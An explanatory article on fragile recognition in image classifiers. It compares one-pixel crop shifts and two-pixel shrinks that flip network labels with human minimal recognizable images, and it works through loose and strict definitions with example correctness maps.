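# Fragile recognition in image classifiers: loose and strict definitions under small shifts and rescalings

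## Image classifiers, crops and small changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "macaque" or "beer bottle". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. A very small change to a picture can change the label they return. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) shows several pairs of pictures where this happens. One pair consists of two square crops from a photograph of a beer bottle, each with sides three fifths as long as the photograph's shorter side. The crops are offset by one pixel, so each has a single row or column at its edge that the other lacks. A person would struggle to tell them apart, but ResNet, a widely used network, classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly.

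Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as labelling them, are also sensitive to small changes. Srivastava and colleagues ran a popular one, YOLO, on windows of 200 by 200 pixels that differed by one row, and got very different boxes and label scores. Hand-picked pairs prove only that such cases exist, not how common they are or whether they matter. Answering those questions first requires knowing what goes into a classifier and what comes out.

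### Scores, labels and correctness

A classifier computes a raw score for every label on its list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most research on this question, has 1,000 labels, so a network for ImageNet produces 1,000 scores. A last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one: a label with score $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This number is the network's confidence in the label. Like probabilities, the confidences across all possible labels lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but labels with a confidence of 0.8 are not necessarily correct 80% of the time.

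An output is correct under the top-1 rule if the true label has the highest confidence, and under the more lenient top-5 rule if the true label is among the five highest. Srivastava and colleagues used top-5 for ImageNet and top-1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. Under the top-5 rule, ResNet's error on the second crop means that "beer bottle" dropped out of the first five labels.

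Even so, the true label could fall out of the top five after only a small drop in its score, because the fifth and sixth labels may have nearly equal scores. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also mapped the confidence of ResNet and two other networks in the true label across all positions of a crop. They found frequent sharp drops between crops only one or two pixels apart, so near-ties cannot account for all of the failures.

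A flip is a change from a correct label to an incorrect one, or the reverse. A label change is any change in the network's top label. If the top label for a picture of a macaque goes from "langur" to "titi monkey", that is a label change but not a flip, because both labels are wrong. Studies can therefore report quite different figures for the same network depending on whether they count flips or label changes.

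### From crop to input

A network normally takes input of one size, which is 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-16, an older standard network. Software must first resize a crop of any other size by computing a new grid of pixels from the old one. Researchers state the size of a crop as P, its side length divided by the shorter side of the full image. A one-pixel shift in the photograph becomes a larger or smaller shift in the network's input, depending on P. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a crop with P = 0.2 has a side of 75 pixels. Resizing enlarges it about threefold, so a one-pixel shift becomes roughly three pixels. With P = 0.8, the side is 300 pixels and resizing shrinks the crop, so the same shift becomes about three quarters of a pixel.

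Srivastava and colleagues report the same results when they cut crops of exactly 224 by 224 pixels and feed them to the network without resizing. They ran this test to check whether the network was reacting to small errors introduced by the resizing software.

Ordinary testing also involves cropping. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) describes the usual ImageNet procedure, which resizes the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and then cuts out a 224 by 224 square. That square has 33 possible positions along each axis, or 1,089 in all, and the standard accuracy figure comes from the central one.

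### Why designers expected small shifts not to matter

Much of the expectation came from how these networks work. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The result is a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the pattern in the weights. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that moves ten pixels to the right produces the same response ten pixels to the right. This is called equivariance. If $A$ is the image, $g$ a shift and $f$ the operation, then $f(g(A)) = g(f(A))$. Classification instead needs invariance, $f(g(A)) = f(A)$, which means the output should stay the same when the picture moves. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) defines the two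 properties this way.

Pooling was supposed to turn equivariance into invariance. It replaces each small window of a feature map with the window's maximum or average. Pooling over the whole map retains how strongly a pattern occurs but not where.

Stride is the number of positions a window moves at each step. A stride of two skips every other position, which halves the height and width of the map and saves a lot of computation. But after a one-pixel shift, two-pixel-wide pooling windows with a stride of two cover different groups of values than before. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues note that the windows line up with the old grid again only when the shift is a multiple of the window's width. The sampling theorem, a result from signal processing, helps explain how much harm this does.

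Newer designs such as vision transformers also use stride. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. As Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT*, cutting and encoding patches that are $p$ pixels wide is mathematically a convolution with stride $p$. In practice, $p$ is often 16.

The expectation that small shifts and rescalings won't affect recognition dates back at least to the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks that Kunihiko Fukushima proposed in 1979 and applied to handwritten characters. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) quotes his claim that the final response is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all". He expected slight changes of shape or size to make no difference either. His experiments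 supported these expectations, even for characters that the network had not seen in training.

Training gave another reason to expect classifiers to tolerate small shifts and rescalings. On each pass through the training photographs, engineers cut a crop of random size from a random place in each one, so the network is as likely to receive a given crop as its neighbour one pixel away, with the same label. A network that fits such data well should learn to ignore the difference.

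Azulay and Weiss tested networks that had both advantages. In their examples, the InceptionResNetV2 network's confidence in the correct label fell abruptly when an object moved or grew by one pixel, and when a filmed otter barely changed its posture. The problem persists with more training data. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a model trained on a very large set of images, on 32 crops from one picture of a golf ball. The crops differed only by sideways shifts, and all of them kept the ball in full view. The model's confidence in the label "golf ball" still varied widely between crops a few pixels apart.

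### Changes that share a name

"Shift", "translation" and "rescaling" each cover more than one operation, and a network can be stable under one of them and unstable under another.

| Change | Content of the picture | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moved window | One line of pixels leaves at one edge, a new line enters at the opposite edge | The rest moves by one pixel |
| Moved object | All of the object stays | Its position against the surround changes |
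| Cyclic shift | The line that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge | An artificial seam appears |
| Shrunk window | Lines leave at the edges, none enter | Resizing magnifies what is left |
| Rescaled image | Everything stays | The displayed size changes |

Turning a camera very slightly moves the crop window across the scene. When the window moves one pixel to the right, the leftmost column of pixels disappears, a new column comes in on the right, and all the others move one place to the left. In an input 224 pixels wide, that replaces less than half a percent of the picture. Shifman and Weiss call this a "realistic" translation, and other papers call it a "crop-shift" or "standard shift".

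Tests that move the object try to keep the content fixed. Azulay and Weiss shrank a photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, pasted it into a black square of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. In a variant, they filled the surround with colours blended from nearby pixels. Both pictures in a pair contain the whole photograph, so lost content cannot explain a label change. However, a small photograph in a large frame is unlike most of the network's training images. The term "object shift" is also loose, because the whole photograph moves, including its background.

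Srivastava and colleagues argue that the difference between moving the window and moving the object matters in practice. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, pooling over larger areas removed most of the label changes caused by moving the object but only a small part of those caused by moving the window. They attribute this to the image borders, where moving the window brings in new patterns and drops old ones, and no amount of pooling can cancel a pattern that was not there before.

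No camera produces a cyclic shift, but because nothing enters or leaves the picture, a designer can prove that a network's output stays the same under one. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) compares a cyclic shift with a moved window, each by 16 pixels both across and down. The two resulting pictures are about 86 percent identical and differ only in a strip along two edges. The cyclic shift fills that strip with pixels from the photograph's opposite edges, while moving the window fills it with new scenery, so the proof does not apply to a moved window. Shifman and Weiss took the network from that work, whose output does not change under cyclic shifts, and moved the window by one pixel instead. They then found the stored photograph that was closest to the picture in the network's internal representation. After a cyclic shift it was the same photograph as before, but after the realistic shift it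 could be quite a different one. Perfect stability under cyclic shifts is therefore weak evidence that a network will be stable when a camera moves or a crop changes.

To shrink a crop, Srivastava and colleagues shorten each side by two pixels and keep the new crop inside the old one. They then resize it to the network's input size, as they did with the original. Reducing a 75-pixel crop to 73 pixels removes about 5 percent of its area, and resizing the smaller crop to the same 224 pixels makes everything that remains appear nearly 3 percent larger. If the result flips, the cause may be either the lost content or the magnification.

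Rescaling an image while keeping all its content isolates the effect of size. Azulay and Weiss enlarged their pasted photograph from 100 to 101 pixels without moving it, and network outputs also changed. Networks can therefore fail even when no content is lost. However, the shrinking experiments used different networks and pictures, and this result does not settle what causes any particular flip in them.

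Some studies of rescaling measure average accuracy rather than changes in individual outputs. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, reduced whole images in steps and recorded, for 20 ImageNet classifiers, the smallest scale at which top-1 accuracy kept a set share of its full-size value. More accurate classifiers tended to keep that share at smaller scales, with a correlation of −0.89. But average accuracy stays the same, however many outputs change, if as many images flip from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is a practical concern because Srivastava and colleagues found the two directions about equally common in their tests of shifts and shrinks.

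An adversarial example is a picture with a faint synthetic pattern added to make the network fail, usually one computed for that picture. Moving or shrinking a crop window adds no such pattern, and Azulay and Weiss chose their one-pixel changes in advance and applied the same ones to every image.

### When a change in output is a fault

A classifier can change its answer after a small crop without being defective. If we keep cutting two pixels from the side of any crop that a network classifies correctly, eventually only a handful of pixels remain, and the network can get the label right only by luck. At some point, therefore, a single cut must turn a correct output into an incorrect one. This is also true of people, and the smallest patches they can recognise are known as minimal images.

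The beer bottle case is harder to excuse, because the crop spans three fifths of the photograph's shorter side and the pixels that changed lie at its very edge. But a single flip between two neighbouring crops doesn't show how many of the other neighbouring crops would also fail, or whether a person shown the same two crops would do better. When does sensitivity to such a change count as fragility?

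## Minimal images that people recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for people's minimal images and measured how abruptly recognition fails when these are reduced further. A minimal image is a patch that people recognise reliably, although they fail to recognise any slightly smaller or coarser version. They call this a "minimal recognizable configuration", or MIRC. They avoided the word "part" because a minimal image need not contain a complete part of anything, and may include only the corner of an eye, for example.

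### The search

The team began with ten greyscale pictures, each 50 by 50 image samples and each showing a different kind of object, such as a horse, an eagle, a ship or a pair of glasses. An image sample is like a pixel, but the number of samples depends on how much detail a picture holds, however large it appears on a screen. The number is twice the highest spatial frequency in the picture, according to the page for the Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project*. If the finest pattern of light and dark repeats ten times across a patch, the patch is 20 samples wide. The team enlarged every patch smoothly to 100 by 100 pixels for display, which added no information.

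Observers looked at a patch for as long as they liked and named the object. If at least half of them got it right, the team made five reduced versions. Four were crops, one from each corner of the patch, and the fifth kept the whole patch at a lower resolution. New observers judged these five, and each version that at least half of them recognised was the starting point for five more. When fewer than half recognised a version, the team followed that branch no further. A patch $x$ with reduced versions $x_1, \dots, x_5$ is minimal if the share of observers who recognise it, $r(x)$, satisfies

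$$r(x) \ge 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad r(x_i) < 0.5 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In *Full interpretation of minimal images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) put each reduction at 20 percent and report that the results barely depend on the exact value of the 50 percent recognition threshold. In a recorded lecture, Ullman described a smaller step, from 50 pixels a side to 48. The difference matters for any comparison with networks. If the 20 percent applies to the side length, a crop keeps only 64 percent of the patch's area, whereas the two-pixel cut that Srivastava and colleagues used on networks keeps about 95 percent of a 75-pixel crop. The reductions that stop people recognising an image are therefore small in absolute terms, perhaps three samples from a side of 15, but proportionally much larger than the cut used on networks.

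Each person saw at most one patch from each picture, because someone who has just recognised a horse in a large patch will recognise it in a smaller one from memory. Casile, Cordier and colleagues measured this effect in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*. They showed 12 hospital patients the reduced versions first, then the minimal images and the full pictures, and finally the reduced versions again. Recognition of the reduced versions rose by 78 percentage points between the first and last showings, although nobody had told the patients whether their answers were right.

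This precaution made the experiment very large. The team tested 3,553 patches on about 14,000 people according to the Weizmann Institute, or more than 15,000 according to Ben-Yosef and colleagues. Most took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the team checked the results against laboratory tests. With about 30 observers per patch, that comes to more than 100,000 judgements, or seven or eight per person.

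### How sharply recognition falls

The minimal images averaged about 15 samples a side. For comparison, Ullman estimates that the fovea, the small central area of the retina where vision is sharpest, takes in about 250 by 250 pixels. Some minimal images were close-ups of a detail and others were coarse views of almost the whole object. They overlapped heavily. Ullman's *Minimal Images Class* gives an average of 16.9 minimal images per object class, so people can recognise the object in a complete picture in many separate ways. This helps explain why people can usually still recognise an object when a full picture loses a small feature, but may fail when a minimal image loses the same feature.

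One published pair comes from a picture of a horse. The two patches look very much alike side by side, but 93 percent of the 30 people who saw the minimal image recognised the horse, while only 3 percent of another 30 recognised it in a slightly reduced version. When Ullman showed the pair to his lecture audience, two people raised their hands for the reduced version and noticeably more did so for the minimal image.

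In another pair, the critical feature is easier to find. About 80 percent of observers recognised a ship in the minimal image, but none did in the reduced version, which lacked the pointed tip of the bow. The many other contours in the patch were not enough for recognition. In other pairs, including some from the picture of a fly, the difference is hard to identify even with both patches in view.

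For each minimal image, the team found the largest drop in recognition rate between it and any of its five reduced versions. These drops averaged 0.57. *Atoms of recognition* also gives a recognition gap for people of 0.71 ± 0.05, which *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* quotes beside the figure for computer models. The 0.71 can hardly be an ordinary average over the same images, since no drop for a minimal image can exceed its largest one, and the largest drops average only 0.57. It probably reflects a set of pairs with unusually steep drops, so 0.57 is the better guide to minimal images in general.

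Sampling error has some effect on these numbers. With 30 observers, a patch that half of all people would recognise will typically score about nine percentage points too high or too low, so some patches near the threshold passed or failed by chance. Picking the largest of five differences also slightly overstates the average drop. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a fall from 93 percent to 3 percent.

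### From averages to individual people

No one in the original experiment judged both patches in a pair, so the gap compares two groups. If the groups are alike and people judge each patch as if they had not seen the other, the share of people who recognise the minimal image but not the reduced one is at least as large as the gap. For example, if only 3 percent of people can recognise the reduced horse, at most 3 percent can recognise both versions, so at least 90 percent must recognise only the minimal image.

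Ullman also argues from the steepness of the drop that people must share very similar internal representations, even of things like battleships, with which their experience varies widely. If people relied on different features, they would lose the object at different stages of the reduction and the average would decline gradually. Instead, nearly everyone fails at the same step. In the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*, he says more strongly that "everybody suddenly loses the ability to identify the object", which hints that recognition is hardwired.

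The data support the first version better than the second. An average gap of 0.57 means only that, on average, at least 57 percent of people stop recognising the object at that step. In one of the published pairs, recognition falls from 88 to 16 percent, so about five people in 30 still recognise the object in the reduced version. Agreement between people also doesn't show that anything is hardwired. They may have learned the same features from similar pictures, or the reduced patch may fit too many other objects for anyone to name the right one.

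### What the search left out

A picture of 50 by 50 samples contains 42,925 square windows, counting every size and position at full resolution. The team tested about 355 patches per picture, including lower-resolution ones. Testing every window with fresh observers would have taken well over a million judgements for one picture, so they followed only the branches that people recognised. They would have missed any recognisable patch that could be reached only through an unrecognised one.

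The same rule means the experiment misses any case in which removing something helps. The team stopped cutting a patch as soon as people failed to recognise the object, but people might have recognised it once a further cut removed a distracting edge. Networks often go from wrong to right in this way, but the experiment can't measure how often people do.

The team also never moved a window sideways. Every step made a patch smaller or coarser, so the results do not directly bear on the one-pixel shifts that change a classifier's label. Each person saw only seven or eight patches, drawn from different pictures, so nobody can map where in one picture a given person succeeds and fails. A network can label every window in a picture, because it does not tire and seeing one window does not affect how it labels the next.

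### Computer models on the same patches

Ullman and colleagues tested five kinds of computer model on their patches. HMAX imitates the stages of processing in the primate visual system. The deformable part model represents an object as a flexible arrangement of parts. A third model classifies pictures by the directions of their edges, and a fourth by counts of small local features. The fifth is a deep convolutional network.

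The models first learned from complete pictures, such as side views of aeroplanes, and then had to pick out minimal images of the same class, such as an aeroplane's tail, from unrelated patches. Each model gave every patch a score for the class, and a patch counted as recognised if its score was above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the model recognised the same share of the class's minimal images as people did. If people recognised 80 percent, so did the model. The model's gap is the share of minimal images it recognised minus the share of reduced versions it recognised at the same threshold.

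The models' average gap was 0.14 ± 0.24, compared with 0.71 for people. Ullman reports that the deep network's gap was slightly negative, because it accepted a few more of the reduced versions than of the minimal images. Accepting these images did not show that the network recognised them, because any classifier will accept 80 percent of a set if the threshold is low enough. The network also accepted many patches unrelated to the object. It did very well on complete pictures of new aeroplanes, but its score for correct recognition on minimal images was only 3 or 4 percent.

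The models may have failed only because they had never seen such small fragments. To test this, the team collected patches that matched a known minimal image, such as the tails of many other aeroplanes, and confirmed with 30 observers per patch that these were also minimal for people. The aeroplane set contained 60 patches. Training on such patches raised correct recognition from 3 to 60 percent. Ullman still considered that low, but the improvement shows that much of the models' original failure came from their training data.

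Ullman and colleagues concluded from these tests that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lack. The models' low accuracy is good evidence that models of the time made poorer use of the information in these patches than people did. The lack of a humanlike drop in the models' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that can barely tell a minimal image from an unrelated patch has little accuracy to lose when the patch shrinks. The patches were also chosen at the point where people fail, which guarantees a drop for people but not for a model. Researchers later ran similar searches with a network in place of the human observers.

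The results on these human-selected patches date from 2016 to 2018. They don't cover vision transformers or models trained on images and text together, so they don't show how today's best classifiers would do.

### The parts inside a minimal image

If people do use features that the models lacked, minimal images are a good place to look for them, because a small loss there has such a large effect on recognition. Ben-Yosef and colleagues (*Cognition*, 2018) asked observers what they could identify inside the patches. On average, people consistently labelled eight elements in a minimal image. In the horse's head, these included the ear, the eye, the mouth and the outline of the mane. At least with unlimited viewing time, people who named the object could also point out its parts.

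The researchers then compared minimal images with their reduced versions to find what had been lost. One reduced image of a man in a suit lacked the left edge of his tie. In another, two contours of a horse's muzzle no longer joined. A third lacked a sharp corner where two contours met, and an image of a ship lacked the characteristic texture of the water beside it. More than one thing can change between two patches, so the researchers tested alternative features and relations, and kept one only if it also separated at least three other pairs.

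The researchers then tested whether each candidate relation helped a computer model label the parts. The model describes a patch as a set of points, contours and regions, and the relations between them, such as one region lying inside another. Given a new patch, it finds several possible matches for each part, tries combinations of them and keeps the one whose relations best match those it has learned. For each type of minimal image, the researchers used 120 examples of the object and 8,000 patches of other things. They kept a new relation in the model if it improved average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks true examples above false ones, by at least one percent.

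A version of the model that used only the relations common in earlier work, the distance and displacement between parts, did not match human labelling. Adding relations such as connected contours improved the model. Ben-Yosef and colleagues say the full model at least partly explains the sudden drop in human recognition, because a reduced patch no longer satisfies a relation that the model checks. However, the researchers had marked the parts in the training examples by hand. The model shows that such relations are useful for recognition, but not whether the brain computes them in the same way.

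### Viewing time and the brain

Ben-Yosef and colleagues doubt that purely feed-forward networks, which pass information in one direction from image to label, can produce such detailed labelling. They propose that viewers make a quick first guess and then check it more slowly, for example by suspecting a horse and then looking for the parts a horse should have. If so, minimal images should take longer to recognise than complete pictures.

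Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What takes the brain so long*, tested this by limiting how long people could look. They assigned people to one of nine viewing conditions. In some, a mask followed the picture, which means a second pattern that interferes with any further processing of the first. Ullman gives these recognition rates from 277 people:

| Viewing time | With mask | Without mask |
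|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 20% | 44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 42% | 48% |
| 1 second | 51% | 58% |
| 2 seconds | 58% | 59% |
| Until the person answered | – | 68% |

A fifth of a second is often enough to recognise a complete picture, but recognition of minimal images was still improving after a full second. The mask reduced recognition most at the shortest viewing time, which suggests that the brain normally keeps processing the patch after it disappears. The groups ranged from 16 to 49 people, so small differences in the table mean little, but the rise from 20 to 68 percent is too large to dismiss. Improvement with extra time doesn't by itself prove that the brain is checking a guess, because a longer look also allows more eye movements. The Weizmann Institute lists a later study that uses eye movements to explain how people perceive minimal images.

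Recordings inside the brain provide more direct evidence. Casile and colleagues studied 12 epilepsy patients in whom surgeons had already implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. For each patient and picture, the researchers first found the boundary where recognition broke down, then showed patches from either side of it for one second each. Recognition fell by 87 percentage points from the minimal images to the reduced versions. A large drop was to be expected because they had fitted the boundary to each person, but it shows that the effect occurs within individuals as well as between groups.

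Nearly identical patches produced clearly different activity, mostly in the frontal lobe and in the temporal lobe, which contains areas important for recognising objects. When patients viewed minimal images, the frontal lobe at first influenced the temporal lobe more than the reverse, typically from about 0.1 seconds after the picture appeared. By about 0.3 seconds, the temporal lobe had the stronger influence. For the reduced versions that patients failed to recognise, the researchers found only the influence from temporal to frontal areas.

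Casile and colleagues take this as evidence against purely feed-forward accounts of recognition. It fits the idea that the brain makes a guess and sends it back for checking. But the analysis of influence is based on six patients and on statistical relations between signals, so it can't establish that the early frontal activity caused recognition.

The recordings also showed that some electrodes, most of them in the temporal lobe, responded differently to the same reduced patch after the patient had seen the full object and learned what the patch showed. So whether a person recognises a patch depends partly on what they have just seen. An ordinary trained image classifier keeps no memory of earlier images, so its response to a given crop stays the same however many related crops it has processed.

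## Loose and strict definitions of fragile recognition

Srivastava and colleagues based their definition of fragility on comparing an image classifier's results across every crop of a photograph. A fragile recognition image (FRI) is a region of an image for which a slight change in size or position causes a large change in the classifier's recognition output.

That sentence alone isn't enough to count FRIs, because it sets no value for "slight" or "large". Srivastava and colleagues defined a large change as a flip between correct and incorrect, and a slight change as either a one-pixel shift or a two-pixel shrink. However, a region can change in several ways, and only some of these changes may cause a flip. The loose definition requires at least one of them to cause a flip, while the strict definition requires all of them to.

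Flips are easy to count, but they are an imperfect measure of large changes. A tiny change in confidence can cause a flip when labels are nearly tied, and a large change can occur without one. Under the top-5 rule, a network's confidence in "beer bottle" could fall from 0.95 to 0.2 without a flip. Any label with a confidence above one sixth is certain to be among the top five, because six labels can't all have more than a sixth of the total.

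### The four types

The search for FRIs starts with a correctness map. The network classifies every square region of the photograph with a fixed side length $S$. At the position of each region's centre, the software records 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the map for $S = 75$ pixels has more than 128,000 entries.

A flip caused by a shift appears in this map as two neighbouring entries with different values. The software finds flips caused by a shrink by comparing the map for side $S$ with the map for side $S-2$.

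Let $r$ be a region and $c(r)$ its entry in the map, 1 or 0. Let $N(r)$ be the set of regions that a single allowed change can produce from $r$. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one" and $\forall$ means "for every". The four types are then:

| Type | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Loose shift | $\exists\, r' \in N_{\text{shift}}(r): c(r') \neq c(r)$ | At least one shift flips the result |
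| Strict shift | $\forall\, r' \in N_{\text{shift}}(r): c(r') \neq c(r)$ | Every shift flips the result |
| Loose shrink | $\exists\, r' \in N_{\text{shrink}}(r): c(r') \neq c(r)$ | At least one shrink flips the result |
| Strict shrink | $\forall\, r' \in N_{\text{shrink}}(r): c(r') \neq c(r)$ | Every shrink flips the result |

Every strict FRI is also a loose one. The condition $c(r') \neq c(r)$ covers both directions, so a misclassified region is also an FRI if a small change makes the network classify it correctly.

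Whether a region is a shrink FRI depends only on the pixels inside it, because every smaller crop lies within it. Whether it is a shift FRI also depends on the pixels just outside, which enter the crop when it moves. A crop pasted into another photograph would therefore remain a shrink FRI but might stop being a shift FRI. Minimal images for people also depend only on what is inside the patch, so shrink FRIs are the more natural comparison.

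### A worked example

Here is an invented correctness map for a very small photograph:

$$
\begin{matrix}
1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\
1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\
1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0
\end{matrix}
$$

The network is right in the top left, wrong almost everywhere else, and right at one lone position near the bottom right. Suppose that a region can shift up, down, left or right. The nine inner entries each have four such neighbours, and the number of neighbours with the opposite value is:

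$$
\begin{matrix}
0 & 2 & 1\\
2 & 2 & 1\\
1 & 1 & 4
\end{matrix}
$$

Eight of the nine inner regions have at least one flipping neighbour and are loose shift FRIs. Only the lone success has four flipping neighbours out of four, so it is the only strict one. Across the nine regions, 14 of the 36 possible shifts cause a flip, or about 39 percent. The same map therefore gives a fragility rate of 89 percent under the loose definition, 11 percent under the strict definition and 39 percent when individual shifts are counted.

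If diagonal shifts also count, each inner region has eight neighbours and the numbers become:

$$
\begin{matrix}
1 & 4 & 2\\
4 & 4 & 2\\
2 & 2 & 8
\end{matrix}
$$

Now all nine regions are loose FRIs, because even the top-left one has an incorrect neighbour across the diagonal. The lone success is still the only strict FRI. The mean share of flipping neighbours barely changes, from 14/36 (about 39 percent) to 29/72 (about 40 percent).

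### What holds for every map

The order of the three rates in the example is no accident. Let $d(r)$ be the share of the regions in $N(r)$ whose result differs from that of $r$. A strict FRI has $d(r) = 1$, and a loose one has $d(r) > 0$. If we score each region 1 when it is an FRI of a given type and 0 when it isn't, its strict score can never exceed $d(r)$, and $d(r)$ can never exceed its loose score. Averaging over all regions gives

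$$\text{strict rate} \;\le\; \text{mean flip rate} \;\le\; \text{loose rate}.$$

The loose, strict and mean flip rates can differ widely. With four allowed shifts, a region that is loose but not strict has one, two or three flipping neighbours, so if the loose rate is 40 percent and the strict rate is zero, the mean flip rate can be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. Tests that apply random shifts estimate something close to the mean, while worst-case tests measure something more like the loose rate.

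When a test allows more changes, the loose rate can only rise or stay the same, because a region that already had a flipping neighbour keeps it. The strict rate can only fall or stay the same, because each added change may produce a neighbour that doesn't flip. The mean can rise or fall. A team that adds diagonal or two-pixel shifts to its test could therefore report more fragility under the loose definition and less under the strict one, even if the network hasn't changed.

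Suppose a network's result at each position were an independent coin toss. With $k$ allowed changes, the loose rate would be $1 - 2^{-k}$ and the strict rate $2^{-k}$. Four changes would give a loose rate of 94 percent and a strict rate of 6 percent, and nine would give 99.8 percent and 0.2 percent. The mean flip rate would be 50 percent in both cases. A low strict rate therefore doesn't show that a network is stable, since even a completely erratic one would have few strict FRIs when many changes are allowed.

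Loose and strict shift FRIs also look different on a map. Wherever a correct area meets an incorrect one, the regions on both sides of the border are loose FRIs, so they form a line about two entries thick along it. A strict shift FRI must differ from all of its neighbours, so it is an isolated point, either a correct entry surrounded by incorrect ones or the reverse. Strict shrink FRIs need not be isolated. If a network were right everywhere at one size and wrong everywhere at a size two pixels smaller, every region of the larger size would be a strict shrink FRI.

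These rates depend on where a network's errors lie as well as on how many there are. For example, two networks might each be wrong at one position in ten at the same crop size. In the first network's map, the errors are scattered so that no two touch or share a neighbour. With four allowed shifts, each error makes loose FRIs of itself and its four neighbours, so half of all regions are loose FRIs. In the second network's map, which has 100 rows and 100 columns, the errors fill the bottom ten rows. Only the two rows that meet at the border between correct and wrong positions are loose FRIs, or 2 percent of the map. A small shift is therefore far more likely to expose an error in the scattered map.

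A network that gets every region wrong has no FRIs, so it is risky to compare the FRI rates of two networks, or of one network at two crop sizes, without also knowing the accuracy on those crops.

Counting both directions also largely explains why Srivastava and colleagues found right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips about equally common. For shifts, this way of counting almost guarantees it, because each neighbouring pair with different results gives one flip in each direction, depending on which region is the starting point. The numbers of correct and incorrect FRIs can still differ. In the example, the only correctly classified region is one FRI, and it makes all four of its misclassified neighbours FRIs too.

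Shrinking lowers average accuracy by the rate of right-to-wrong flips minus the rate of wrong-to-right flips, apart from small effects at the photograph's edges. If a two-pixel reduction barely lowers average accuracy, the two rates must be nearly equal.

### Details left open

Srivastava and colleagues write that a region can shift "in various directions" and that they compared neighbouring pixels in the correctness map, but they do not say whether diagonal neighbours count. The caption to their diagram of the method describes a loose shift FRI as one for which a shift "in any direction" gives an incorrect classification. Their main definition shows that "any" here means "some" rather than "every". The caption also mentions only failures, whereas the main definition includes changes from an incorrect to a correct classification.

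Diagonals matter more for strict FRIs than the worked example suggests. If only the four regions that share an edge count as neighbours, a map that alternates between right and wrong like a chessboard would make every region a strict FRI. When diagonals also count, giving eight neighbours, two adjacent regions can never both be strict. If a correct region has only incorrect neighbours, each of those neighbours also touches another incorrect one, so it isn't strict. At most one region in each two-by-two block can therefore be strict, and the strict rate can't exceed about 25 percent.

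The number of shrunken regions is also unclear. Nine crops with a side of $S-2$ pixels are possible, because the square can start zero, one or two pixels from the left edge of the original region and zero, one or two from the top. Srivastava and colleagues say only that the region can shrink "in different ways". They may have used all nine crops, the four corner crops and the centred one, or only the four corner crops, as in the search for human minimal images. They can't have used the centred crop alone, because the loose and strict definitions would be the same if only one change were allowed.

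In the coin-toss case, going from nine crops to four would raise the strict rate from 0.2 to 6 percent. Real networks usually give neighbouring crops similar results, so the actual difference would be smaller, but a laboratory trying to reproduce a published strict rate would still need to know which crops the original researchers used. The loose rate is less sensitive to this choice, though adding crops can only raise it.

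### Is a strict shrink FRI a minimal image?

Srivastava and colleagues describe the relation between strict shrink FRIs and human minimal images with varying force. They introduce strict shrink as the type "most analogous" to minimal images, later call the two equivalent, and in their comparison with people add that the FRIs must be of small size. The cautious version is the best supported, because the two definitions differ in several ways:

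| | Strict shrink FRI | Human minimal image (MIRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of step | Two pixels off the side, whatever the region's size | 20 percent |
| Reduced versions | Up to nine crops | Four corner crops and one coarser copy |
| Loss of resolution | Not tested | Tested by the coarser copy |
| Threshold | One network is right or wrong | At least half of observers recognise the patch, and fewer than half recognise each reduced version |
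| Direction of flip | Either | Recognised to unrecognised only |
| Size of region | Any | Small in practice |

The direction of the flip is the easiest difference to remove. A minimal image has $c(r) = 1$ and $c(r') = 0$ for every reduced version $r'$. The strict definition also admits the reverse case, $c(r) = 0$ and $c(r') = 1$ for every $r'$, where the network fails on a region but succeeds on every slightly smaller crop of it. Such a region is close to the opposite of a minimal image, because it contains something that prevents recognition. When Srivastava and colleagues tested FRIs on people, they excluded these regions by using only FRIs that the network had classified correctly before the change.

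A strict shrink FRI can take up most of a photograph, so it need not be minimal in the everyday sense. The formal condition for a human minimal image also sets no upper limit on size, but these images are small because people still recognise larger patches after a cut. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the broader notion of fragile recognition is of no use for human vision, since people's recognition becomes fragile only when little of the object is visible. The human search began with complete pictures, so it supports this premise for cuts, but the premise remains an assumption for shifts because Ullman and colleagues never moved a patch sideways.

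A deeper problem with the step size is that failure on slightly smaller crops does not imply failure on much smaller ones. Suppose a network recognises a region with a 75-pixel side and fails on all nine crops with a 73-pixel side. It might still recognise one of the 60-pixel corner crops that a 20 percent cut would produce, because removing content often helps networks, as the wrong-to-right flips show. If it did, the region would be a strict shrink FRI but would not meet the human criterion.

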